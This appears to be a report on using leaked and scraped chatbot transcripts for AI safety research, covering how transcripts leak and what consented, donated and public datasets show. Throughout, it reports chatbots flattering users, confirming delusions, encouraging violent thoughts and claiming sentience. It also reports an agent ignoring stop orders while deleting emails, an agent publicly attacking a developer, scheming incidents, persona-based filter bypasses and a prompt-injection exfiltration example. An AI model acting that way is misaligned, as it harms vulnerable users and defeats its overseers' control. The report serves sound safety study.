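# Leaked AI Conversations as Evidence for Safety Research: Their Value and the Ethics of Using Them

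## What is leaked AI conversation data, and how does it become available?

Leaked AI conversation data is records of people's conversations with chatbots that outsiders can read without those people having knowingly agreed to it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. The companies that operate these chatbots usually store what both sides write. Since 2025, leaks have exposed such records by the hundred thousand, and in one case by the hundred million. People who work on AI safety, the study of how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it, are interested in these records because they show how the systems behave with real users rather than in tests.

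In early 2026, an independent security researcher known as Harry revealed that Chat & Ask AI, a phone app whose makers claim more than 50 million users, had left its users' messages open to outsiders. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, he had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and he extracted and analysed a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages. Some people had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly or for help with a suicide note. Others had asked how to make methamphetamine. According to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*, Harry alerted the developer, Codeway, on 20 January 2026. Codeway reportedly fixed the problem within hours.

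A transcript is the record of a conversation between a person and an AI system, including the messages of both. Leaked data is data that became available to outsiders without the informed agreement of the people in it. Because this definition depends on whether those people agreed, it covers a careless setting as well as a break-in, and a leak need not involve a crime. The provenance of a dataset is the history of how it was created, got out and reached the researcher. Harry's sample has a short provenance. Users typed into an app, the operator misconfigured its storage, and Harry copied part of the contents. A file downloaded from a forum may have passed through many people, any of whom could have altered it.

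Many transcripts contain personal data, which is information relating to a person who is or can be identified. This includes names and email addresses, as well as a combination of details, such as someone's job, town and illness, that fits only one person. Research on people ordinarily requires informed consent, which means that participants agree to take part knowing what the study involves and what its risks are. An ethics review board must also approve the plan before the work starts. This board is called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States and often a research ethics committee (REC) or research ethics board (REB) elsewhere. Researchers normally recruit participants and talk to them before the study begins, but leaked conversations have already taken place, and researchers may have no way to contact the people in them.

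### How the routes differ

The known cases fall under four routes, which differ in what the user did and in who was at fault.

| Route | What the user did | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | Used the service as normal | The intruder, often helped by an operator's weak security |
| Exposed database | Used the service as normal | The operator, who left the store open |
| Shared link that a search engine or archive copied | Made a link to show a conversation to someone | Disputed between the operator, who left the page open to search engines, and the user, who created it |
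| Prompts that trackers or resellers passed on | Used the service, sometimes with a privacy setting switched on | The operator who installed the tracker, or a company between the user and the model |

Leaked data excludes conversations that people publish on purpose. Someone who posts a screenshot of a chatbot's strange answer on social media has decided that strangers may read it. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Meta's AI app has a share function that publishes chats to a public feed called Discover, and that many users did not realise their chats were going there. Chats shared unknowingly count as leaked data because the users never agreed to publication, but a researcher who comes across one cannot tell it from a deliberate post.

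### Hacks

Hacked data is leaked data that someone took by breaking into a system. On 8 November 2026 an intruder had access to the systems of NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models, after exploiting a flaw in the open-source software that runs models on its servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) reports the loss of account details for about 100 users and the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. The intruder could also have seen users' requests passing through one server that day, including those made in the company's confidential mode.

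Two other break-ins in 2026 hit hosting providers, companies that run models for other businesses. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI disclosed its second incident, which exposed customer data and some chats with the AI assistant in Notion, a note-taking and office program. People who typed into Notion had little reason to know that Fireworks handled their words. Together AI announced in its notice *Security event* that a subset of the prompts (the text a user or app sends to a model) that customers had sent in June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent put a password-like credential into the company's public code. An outsider used the credential to download prompt samples that Together AI had stored privately for software testing.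 As in many hacks, the operator's mistake and the intruder's act both contributed.

Published figures for the size of hacks are small or missing. They are weak evidence of how much data was taken, because the thief publishes no count and the victim can report only what it can reconstruct from its logs.

### Exposed databases

An exposed database is one that its operator has mistakenly left open to outsiders. The app Chat & Ask AI stored its users' messages in Firebase, a Google storage service, with the access rules set wrongly. Harry wrote a program to look for this error and found it in 103 of the 200 iPhone apps he scanned, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026).

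Chat & Ask AI's store held a file for each user containing their complete chat history with timestamps, the name they had given the chatbot and the model that had answered. The app is a "wrapper" that passes messages to the user's choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A leak at one small company therefore included responses from several large companies' models, labelled by model, although none of the large companies had lost any data. The totals average about 12 messages per person, so either a typical user's file was short or a minority of heavy users wrote most of the text. Hackread points out that it is hard to establish whether anyone else copied the store before Harry found it.

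In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported a similar lapse at 302.ai, another go-between that gives customers access to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini. Its publicly accessible storage contained 17.6 million files, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). Images, video and audio made up nearly all of the data by size. More than 144,000 of the files, under one per cent, were chat logs. Each contained the user's prompts, the model's replies, the model's name and the time. Some also contained dates of birth, contact details and home addresses, which the users had probably typed in themselves. Multiple logs came from the customer-support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer, whose customers had presumably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews found no evidence that anyone with bad intentions had downloaded the files, and the data went offline after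 its researchers contacted the company.

Children's conversations have been exposed in the same way. In January 2026, security researchers discovered that Bondu, which makes a talking AI toy, had left more than 50,000 chat logs accessible through a web page to anyone with a Gmail account (OECD, *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw*, 2026).

### Shared links

A shared link is a web address that a user creates to show a conversation to others, and anyone who has or finds the address can open it. When the user presses the share button, the operator saves a snapshot of the conversation as a separate web page (Nolan, 2026, *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*). The link gives no access to the user's account or other chats. A search engine's crawler, a program that goes from page to page and records what it finds,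 may reach the snapshot. The conversation can then appear in a stranger's search results, even if the user meant it for one colleague.

The first large case involved ChatGPT, in the summer of 2025. OpenAI had added an option that let search engines find a shared conversation. Users had to choose it, and a disclaimer warned them that the chat could appear in search results. Google nevertheless listed over 4,500 conversations, some of them highly personal, and OpenAI withdrew the option soon after the press noticed. Early counts of such leaks depend on how thoroughly someone has searched, and this one rose more than twentyfold when it emerged that a researcher had scraped (collected in bulk with a program) nearly 100,000 of the listed conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described the contents: alleged non-disclosure agreements, discussions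 of confidential contracts, people trying to make sense of their relationships, and many requests for LinkedIn posts.

Another leak, in August 2025, exposed more than 370,000 chats with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button carried no disclaimer, and links to shared chats were automatically published on Grok's website, where search engines could find them. Nolan reports that the chats included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. Two users whom *Forbes* traced did not know that their chats were public. Grok's users had only pressed "share", without ticking a box as ChatGPT's users had, and this difference matters for any argument about what they agreed to.

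Like search engines, the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old versions of web pages, also copies shared conversations. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* reports that a researcher found more than 130,000 conversations with these and other chatbots there. Removing a page from search results does not delete the archive's copy.

In July 2026, a year after the ChatGPT episode, shared Claude conversations appeared in Google's search results, as they had at least once before. Members of a Reddit forum noticed them over a weekend, and some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats and that people who share a conversation make it public. The results soon disappeared from Google, but when Nolan wrote, many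 of the pages still opened for anyone who had the link.

### Trackers and resellers

A tracker is code from an outside company, usually in advertising or analytics, that a website's operator adds to its pages to record what visitors do. In *Penny for Your Prompts* (2027), which became available in October 2026 ahead of its formal publication, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues tested whether trackers on chatbot sites also pick up conversations. They typed set prompts into 42 sites, 25 for general use and 17 for health, law or education. They used prompts such as a request for a dentist in a named neighbourhood or, on the health sites, a message about symptoms of anxiety and an interest in medication. They then recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for the words they had planted in the prompts.

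Twenty-one of the 42 sites sent the conversation's title to trackers, and nine sent the prompt word for word. Titles leak because trackers routinely read page titles, which on a newspaper's site are headlines. A chatbot site generates a title for each conversation by summarising what the user asked, so the same code collects the gist of a private question. Of the 13 general-purpose sites that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, which lets the recipient link the question to a named person.

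Bekos and colleagues used free accounts with default settings, accepted all cookies, worked from the eastern United States and did not test phone apps. Because they used their own prompts, the audit shows what the sites transmit but does not count real conversations. The text ends up in the records of advertising and analytics firms, so safety researchers are unlikely to see it unless one of those firms leaks or sells it.

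Prompts can also leak after they leave the app. Many apps send them to a router, a service that picks a provider for each request, and the provider may pass them on again. Any service that relays requests can read them, because it has to forward the text to a model. Okta's *free tokens for sale* adds that grey-market resellers have a motive to keep the prompts and answers, because they can use them to train their own models.

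HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, set out to detect such reading. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained secrets that existed nowhere else, including unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos knew that somebody had read that prompt, and which model, router and privacy setting it had gone through.

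Some of those who took the bait were hackers stealing data from three hosting providers, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). None of the providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the hackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, an instruction not to store the text, but this doesn't stop an intruder from copying the text as it arrives.

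Others obtained conversations without a break-in. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes sellers on an open marketplace who offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and collected what came through. One person in France copied passwords out of two prompts and tried them by hand. A Chinese AI lab fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of those that carried a no-collection or zero-retention flag. One link appeared 24 days later in a workplace chat, where people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos has since identified the Chinese firm MiniMax as the company whose infrastructure exposed users' data despite their opt-outs.

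The planted secrets are strong evidence that outsiders read prompts, since a key that exists in only one place must have been taken from there, but they cannot show how many real customers lost data. Dragos considers it almost certain that the hackers copied customers' requests along with the bait. In response to the findings, OpenRouter, a large router, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had dropped three providers, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 of the model connections it offers and notified the customers who might be affected.

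### Why a transcript reveals so much

A leaked chatbot conversation can reveal more about a person than a leaked password or search query. A password reveals almost nothing about its owner, who can change it in a minute. A search query reveals more, but it is usually only a few keywords. If a tenant searches for "eviction notice period", the query suggests a housing problem. If she asks a chatbot instead, she might explain that she lost her job in March after a breakdown, that her brother guaranteed the rent and doesn't know she is behind, and that she wants help with a letter to the landlord, whose name and address she supplies. When the chatbot asks what she can afford, she might also list her debts.

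Length accounts for part of the difference. Bekos and colleagues note that chatbot users describe symptoms, legal situations and money worries in detail and keep adding to them over extended conversations. The other part is that users explain why they are asking, because a chatbot gives better answers with that context. They also mention other people, such as the brother and the landlord in the tenant's transcript, who never opened the app, pressed a share button or accepted a privacy policy.

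That detail also makes transcripts valuable for safety research. Researchers can use a test prompt to establish that a chatbot will discuss suicide methods, but a transcript can also show who was asking, what they had said beforehand, how the system responded and what they wrote next. Few people outside the AI companies can normally see this information. The tenant and her brother gain nothing directly from being studied, and a careless researcher could harm them again. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they may use records that someone else exposed or stole, when the people in them never agreed to be studied. If they may, they also have to decide which records to use, for what purpose and with what protection for those people.

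## What can outside researchers see without leaked data?

A researcher who can answer a question with data that people agreed to share has little excuse for using stolen data. The case for leaked transcripts therefore depends on the claim that nothing else shows how AI systems treat real users. Outsiders do have other sources of deployment data, meaning records of an AI system in actual use rather than in tests. AI companies publish statistics about their own traffic, and occasionally open their records to a chosen outsider. Some users let researchers record or copy their conversations, and many people post transcripts on social media.

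### What companies publish about their own traffic

The companies hold by far the fullest records. OpenAI released its first detailed study of ChatGPT's users in September 2025, co-written with the Harvard economist David Deming. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use on consumer accounts only, from the product's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, and sorts a representative sample of conversations by topic. The sample contained 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, although some press reports say 1.5 million users.

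United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* describes a study in which no researcher read a message. AI models removed personal information from the text and then classified it. The researchers worked in a "data clean room", a closed computing environment where they could run only pre-approved queries and received results only for groups of 100 or more users.

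Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of conversations. De Vynck reports in *ChatGPT's most searched* that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent, and games and role play for 0.4 per cent. OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small" and contrasted it with other research that ranks therapy among the main uses of chatbots. Outsiders can't inspect how the classifier distinguished requests for practical guidance from pleas for help phrased as such requests. The categories also record only what people wanted from ChatGPT, so a request for a diet plan would count as practical guidance whether the plan it gave was sensible or dangerous.

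Anthropic studies its traffic with a tool called Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it turns conversations into statistics without anyone reading the conversations. Suppose the tenant in the earlier example, who was behind on her rent and wanted help with a letter, had written to Claude.

1. **Summary.** A model reads her conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, with an instruction to leave out private details. Its answer might be "help writing to a landlord about late rent". Clio computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns, directly.
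2. **Cluster.** Software converts the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the groups settle. The tenant's summary would land among other people's letters to landlords.
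3. **Description.** A model looks at samples from the group and writes a title and a short account of what they have in common, again without private details.
4. **Aggregate.** Clio gathers the small clusters into larger ones. An analyst first sees a broad heading such as writing assistance, with its share of all traffic, and can open it to find the letters to landlords.

In the final output, the tenant appears only as one unit in a count. Clio also discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model deletes descriptions that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented transcripts with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no cluster with private data came through. However, aggregation doesn't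 protect privacy perfectly. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker could extract private information from such summaries.

Clio is good at finding patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to uncover and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines. But it often misses rare events, because it removes small clusters to protect people's privacy. If Claude gave one user instructions for something terrible, and nobody else had a similar conversation, the cluster would be too small to appear in the results. The published results also leave out business customers and everyone who reaches Claude through another company's software, as the users of Chat & Ask AI did.

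Anthropic has since used Clio to look for harm directly. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The team, which included two researchers affiliated with the University of Toronto, looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand their moral judgements to the AI, or let it take over personal decisions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. For false beliefs, "severe" meant that the AI had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information.

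Opus graded 0.076 per cent of the sampled conversations, roughly 1,100, as severe for false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's beliefs. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe grades were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent, and stayed below 1 per cent in software development. In one cluster of severe cases, Claude had answered users' stories of surveillance and persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe grades got more thumbs-up than average, so a company that relied on ratings would have taken them for successes.

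The privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. If a user came back the next day with a stronger version of the same delusion, the analysis treated the two conversations as unrelated. It also missed users who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again, so the team regards its figures for actual harm (0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs) as lower bounds. More than 95 per cent of the grades given by Opus, the grader, fell within one step of a human's, but this check is weaker than it sounds. On a four-step scale, a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one step on every case except the severe ones.

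Anthropic published its grading prompts, so another team can apply the method to other conversations, but not to the ones Anthropic studied, because the raw transcripts are private. Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why companies withhold transcripts: users share sensitive material, reading it can distress reviewers, there is far too much for people to read, and competitors could learn about the company's customers. An outsider might suspect that a Claude model grading other Claude models overlooks faults they share. Testing this would require the transcripts, or at least a sample for a human to regrade. The company also decides which product and which week to study, what counts as harm, and whether to publish at all.

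Outsiders can at least compare companies' findings about ordinary use. Deming's *I Read the AI Usage Reports* reviews usage studies from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including his own, and reports that most people use AI for ordinary help with ordinary problems. It is somewhat reassuring that studies from three rivals agree, but there is no second source for the rate at which Claude confirms delusions.

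### Conversations that users agreed to share

A consented corpus is a collection of conversations whose users knew beforehand that researchers would receive them. WildChat is the largest public one from everyday use. It offered users free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without identifying details. It contains 1,039,785 transcripts from April 2023 to May 2024, when the models behind ChatGPT were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Anyone can rerun an analysis of WildChat and read the conversations it counted.

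LMSYS-Chat-1M, a corpus of similar size, holds a million conversations with 25 models, collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. ShareLM is smaller and collects chats from volunteers through a browser plug-in.

All three are open to selection bias, meaning that the conversations collected may differ systematically from the rest. Tamkin and colleagues compared the two large corpora with Claude's traffic. Coding made up 15 to 25 per cent of conversations in each, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people tested what a model could or would do. People who know that strangers will read their words may also keep their worst troubles to themselves. The conversations are also short. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 2.5 turns in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

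Even so, researchers have used WildChat to find failures that a count of complaints would miss. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 annotate 100,000 of WildChat's English conversations. The model found failures in 63 per cent of them. In 79 per cent of the failures the user gave no sign of a problem, and in only 12 per cent did the user's messages make the problem clear; the rest were mixed. Often the user simply left. In other cases the chatbot answered a different question from the one the user meant, or gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

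The reliability of the 79 per cent figure depends on the annotation. Opus 4.6 and a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed on whether and how a conversation had failed in 94 per cent of cases when they worked from lists of tags, such as "user expresses frustration", that models had compiled in an earlier pass. When they worked from the transcripts alone, agreement dropped to 86 per cent, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, fell from 0.84 to 0.62. Two models given the same tags will tend to agree even if the tags are wrong. A silent exit is also ambiguous, because satisfied users leave without comment too, and most of the conversations contained only one user message. Among the longer conversations, invisible failures made up 50 per cent.

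The age of the models matters more. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single-message exchanges from WildChat and had newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the same prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. The 63 per cent figure therefore describes chatbots of 2023 and 2024, not current ones. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, and the same few patterns dominated, so the description of how chatbots fail is less out of date than the estimate of how often they fail.

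The rerun could not cover longer conversations, because a user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, and nobody knows what the user would have written after a different one. Potts and Sudhof also excluded conversations that WildChat's makers had tagged as adversarial or explicit, which removed much of the deliberate misuse that interests safety researchers. WildChat users were also chatting, not giving an agent control of their email or files.

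Researchers keep returning to these datasets because they lack newer ones. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, July 2026) analysed 128,569 conversations to see whether people learn anything while chatbots help them. About 97 per cent came from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest from ShareChat, a more recent collection. Even researchers at large AI companies may have no better data for a published study. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft, wanted to detect replies that might harm a user psychologically, such as a chatbot's claim to have feelings or a suggestion that it is better company than people are. Labelled examples were scarce, so they trained their detectors on 47,062 replies to artificial prompts, then tried them on WildChat and other existing datasets. Because they checked only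 replies that the detectors had flagged, they could not estimate how common such behaviour is.

### Transcripts that people donate

Some people harmed by chatbots will give researchers their full chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat histories of 19 users who had developed delusions while talking to chatbots. With approval from an ethics review board, the team invited volunteers between September 2025 and January 2026 to upload their logs and fill in a survey in which every question was optional. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which removed identifying details before sharing them. Relatives supplied some of the logs.

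The 19 histories contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. One user died by suicide during a conversation. Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did and had a model apply them to every message. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattery or undue agreement), and in 21 per cent the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

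This is the most detailed evidence available on how such episodes unfold, and journalists who investigated several of the cases corroborated events in the logs. But it cannot show how common the episodes are, because Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusion. Without a comparison group of users who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well, nobody can tell whether 80 per cent is specific to dangerous conversations or roughly what any heavy user of the same model would have seen. Nearly nine in ten of the chatbot messages came from GPT-4o.

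Researchers can, however, use donated logs to test models that did not exist when the conversations took place. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) cut the histories of 18 of these users into windows of up to 20 messages. They gave each newer model the real conversation up to a certain user message and recorded its reply. They then returned to the original text for the next test, so the new model's replies never changed the conversation. In the original windows, 86 per cent of the scored replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion. The figure was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4 and about 70 per cent for one version of Grok 4.20.

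Part of that improvement comes from how the windows were selected. Moore and colleagues picked them because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, and when they ran GPT-4o again on the same text, it scored only 50 per cent. The comparison among newer models is sounder because the windows were not chosen based on those models' responses.

The same project shows that long conversations are hard to anonymise, a problem that better recruitment will not solve. When the team placed 350 earlier messages before a 20-message window, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent, so long histories matter for safety. But Moore and colleagues judged that they could not reliably remove identifying details from the longer versions, and they released only the 20-message windows. Eight team members had checked these by hand after software replaced names and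 other identifiers. Outside researchers therefore cannot verify the effect of length with the released data.

Accounts of chatbot use are easier to collect than chat logs. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 reports, some from the people affected and some from people who knew them. The researchers keep the free-text answers private and will consider requests for the coded data under a formal agreement. A report can describe a hospital stay or a broken marriage that might not appear in a transcript, but readers have to rely on the reporter's memory of what the chatbot wrote.

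### Posts on social media

People also publish transcripts deliberately, often because an AI system did something alarming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched such posts for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what developers or users want. Most earlier evidence of scheming came from laboratory tests, and critics objected that these were artificial or pushed models into bad behaviour.

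From October 2025 to March 2026, the team at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected 3.39 million posts from X. Each mentioned AI together with words for deception or alarm and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap model discarded the obviously irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the strength of the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging posts about the same event, the team had 698 incidents with a score of 5 or more. In one incident, an AI agent ignored repeated orders to stop while it deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails. In the highest-scoring incident, a volunteer rejected code that an agent had offered to matplotlib, a widely used software library. The agent then wrote and published a blog post that attacked him by name.

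Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while posts on the subject rose 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think this may reflect more scheming, but they say people may instead have become better at reporting it. More people were also using agents, and posts on X don't show how many uses went well. Nearly three quarters of the incidents had the minimum score of 5, which the scoring guide allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility. Screenshots are easy to fake, and the team relied mainly on the scoring model to mark down implausible ones.

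The posts also have a bias that no filter can correct. Users can only post about bad behaviour they notice, and the behaviour in question is covert, so an agent that successfully deceives its user produces no post. If most failures in WildChat passed without comment, the share that reaches X must be very small, and it will favour clumsy, funny or dramatic failures.

Migliarini and colleagues avoid this problem by studying conversations that were public from the start. X users can summon Grok by tagging its account in a discussion. The team's dataset, @GrokSet, covers 182,707 such threads from March to early October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, such as which Nigerian presidential candidate was the most competent. They got past its safety filters by asking it to adopt a persona or match their tone, without using technical tricks.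 To protect users and comply with X's rules, the team released post IDs instead of text. Researchers have to fetch the text from X, so they can't retrieve posts that users have since deleted.

People chose to publish these posts, and most of those who posted the scheming reports wanted attention. Hardly anyone tags Grok in public to ask about a lump in their breast, so @GrokSet is very poor evidence about private advice, though it is good evidence about how a chatbot behaves in front of an audience.

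### Access by permission or by law

A company can let a chosen outsider see what the public cannot. Two examples are Deming's part in the ChatGPT study and the investigation of OpenAI agents that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published in August 2026. METR investigated agents in a cybersecurity test that had got out of hand, not the public's conversations. Both Deming and METR depended on the company's cooperation.

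Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a more regular process, modelled on aviation accident investigation. Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction, and an AI agent that reads it sends its user's private files to a stranger. Outsiders learn only that the files got out. To find out why, an investigator would need the agent's activity log, including its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. That might show whether the agent mistook the email for an order from its user. The investigator would also need documentation of the system and the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers, and the businesses that deploy agents, to keep this material and give it to investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain it, because contributions are voluntary and the material is sensitive.

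So far, companies' legal duties to disclose information are mostly to regulators. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for an account of the "chain of events" and an analysis of root causes, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained what information the analysis should be based on. De Vynck reports that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Lawsuits also sometimes make individual chat logs public, but none of this gives academic researchers a right to query the data.

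An investigation also needs an incident to start it, so it would miss failures that no one noticed. Pre-approved queries like those United Nations University describes would suit those cases better. An outside team could request the share of conversations about suicide in which ChatGPT mentioned a crisis line, by month and model, and receive only totals. Anthropic's grading pipeline already produces rates of this kind, so the technical obstacles look modest. The company holding the data would still have to approve the question, and the outside team couldn't check the grades against the conversations.

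### The gap that remains

| Source | Who supplies it, on what terms | Period | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company studies | OpenAI and Anthropic, under their own policies | Up to December 2025 | How common a pattern is | Rare cases, harm across several chats, whatever the company withholds |
| WildChat | Users who gave up their logs for free access | 2023–24 | Everyday errors that users overlook | Current models, agents, long conversations |
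| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a site for comparing models | 2023 | Responses to deliberate testing | Ordinary private use |
| Donated transcripts | People who report harm, or their relatives | Collected 2025–26 | How harm builds up over thousands of messages | How common it is |
| Posts on X | Users who chose to post | March 2025 – March 2026 | Behaviour that someone noticed, or that happened in public | Private use, successful deception |
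| Permission or law | Companies, to selected outsiders and regulators | Recent | Causes of a known incident | Failures that nobody reported |

No source in the table gives outsiders recent, private, full-length conversations from a broad mix of users, with the replies included, in a form they can check. Whether that justifies turning to leaked data depends on the question. The donated logs already establish that a chatbot can encourage a violent user, and researchers can replay the published windows to learn which of two new models handles delusions better, so neither question requires a leak. The scarcity claim is much stronger for questions about rates. No outsider can test Anthropic's 0.076 per cent, or find out whether the figure for a smaller company with weaker safeguards is ten times higher.

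The case for using leaked data is strongest for a comparison that the delusion studies lack, between people who came to harm and people who talked to the same model for just as long and did not. The exposed store at Chat & Ask AI held complete user histories of the kind this comparison needs. But a research team could also recruit ordinary heavy users and pay them for their logs, much as Moore and colleagues recruited people who had been through a crisis. That would be slow and expensive, the volunteers would not be typical, and the team would face the same difficulty in removing identifying details from long histories. Still, a researcher who argues that only leaked data will do should be able to explain why such a study would fail.

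## What have leaked and scraped transcripts shown about AI failures, and how reliable is it?

Most of what outsiders have learned about AI failures from leaked transcripts comes from shared links, chiefly to ChatGPT conversations. Journalists and academics have searched tens of thousands of these conversations. The exposed databases hold far more text, but so far they have led to news stories and hardly any research.

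### The main collections

The Washington Post published the best-known analysis in November 2025. It used investigator Henk van Ess's list to download 93,268 ChatGPT conversations from the Internet Archive, then kept the 47,000 mainly English conversations from June 2024 or later. People sorted a random sample of 500 by topic, and two OpenAI models sorted 2,000, including the same 500. Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025) summarises the results.

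Three months earlier, the Wall Street Journal had looked for delusions in 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that users had shared online since May 2023. Its reporters read more than 100 of the unusually long ones, according to Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*. In Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), Van Ess, who publishes his own investigations in a newsletter, reported 110,000 archived ChatGPT conversations and described three.

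*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of 142,808 conversations from links that users of five chatbots shared between April 2023 and October 2025. ChatGPT accounts for 102,740 of them and Claude for only 946. An ethics review board approved the collection. The team used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, published the transcripts for non-commercial research, and continues to add new ones.

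These collections probably overlap a good deal. The Post worked from van Ess's list of archived links, and Yan and colleagues searched the same archive. If two of the analyses agree, they may have counted many of the same conversations, so the second adds less support than an independent study would.

### What the chatbots did wrong

The most serious failure in the ChatGPT links is that the chatbot encouraged delusions. The Journal found dozens of cases among the long conversations. In one conversation of hundreds of queries, ChatGPT confirmed that it was in contact with extraterrestrials and said the user came from the planet Lyra. In another, it predicted that the Antichrist would cause a financial apocalypse within two months.

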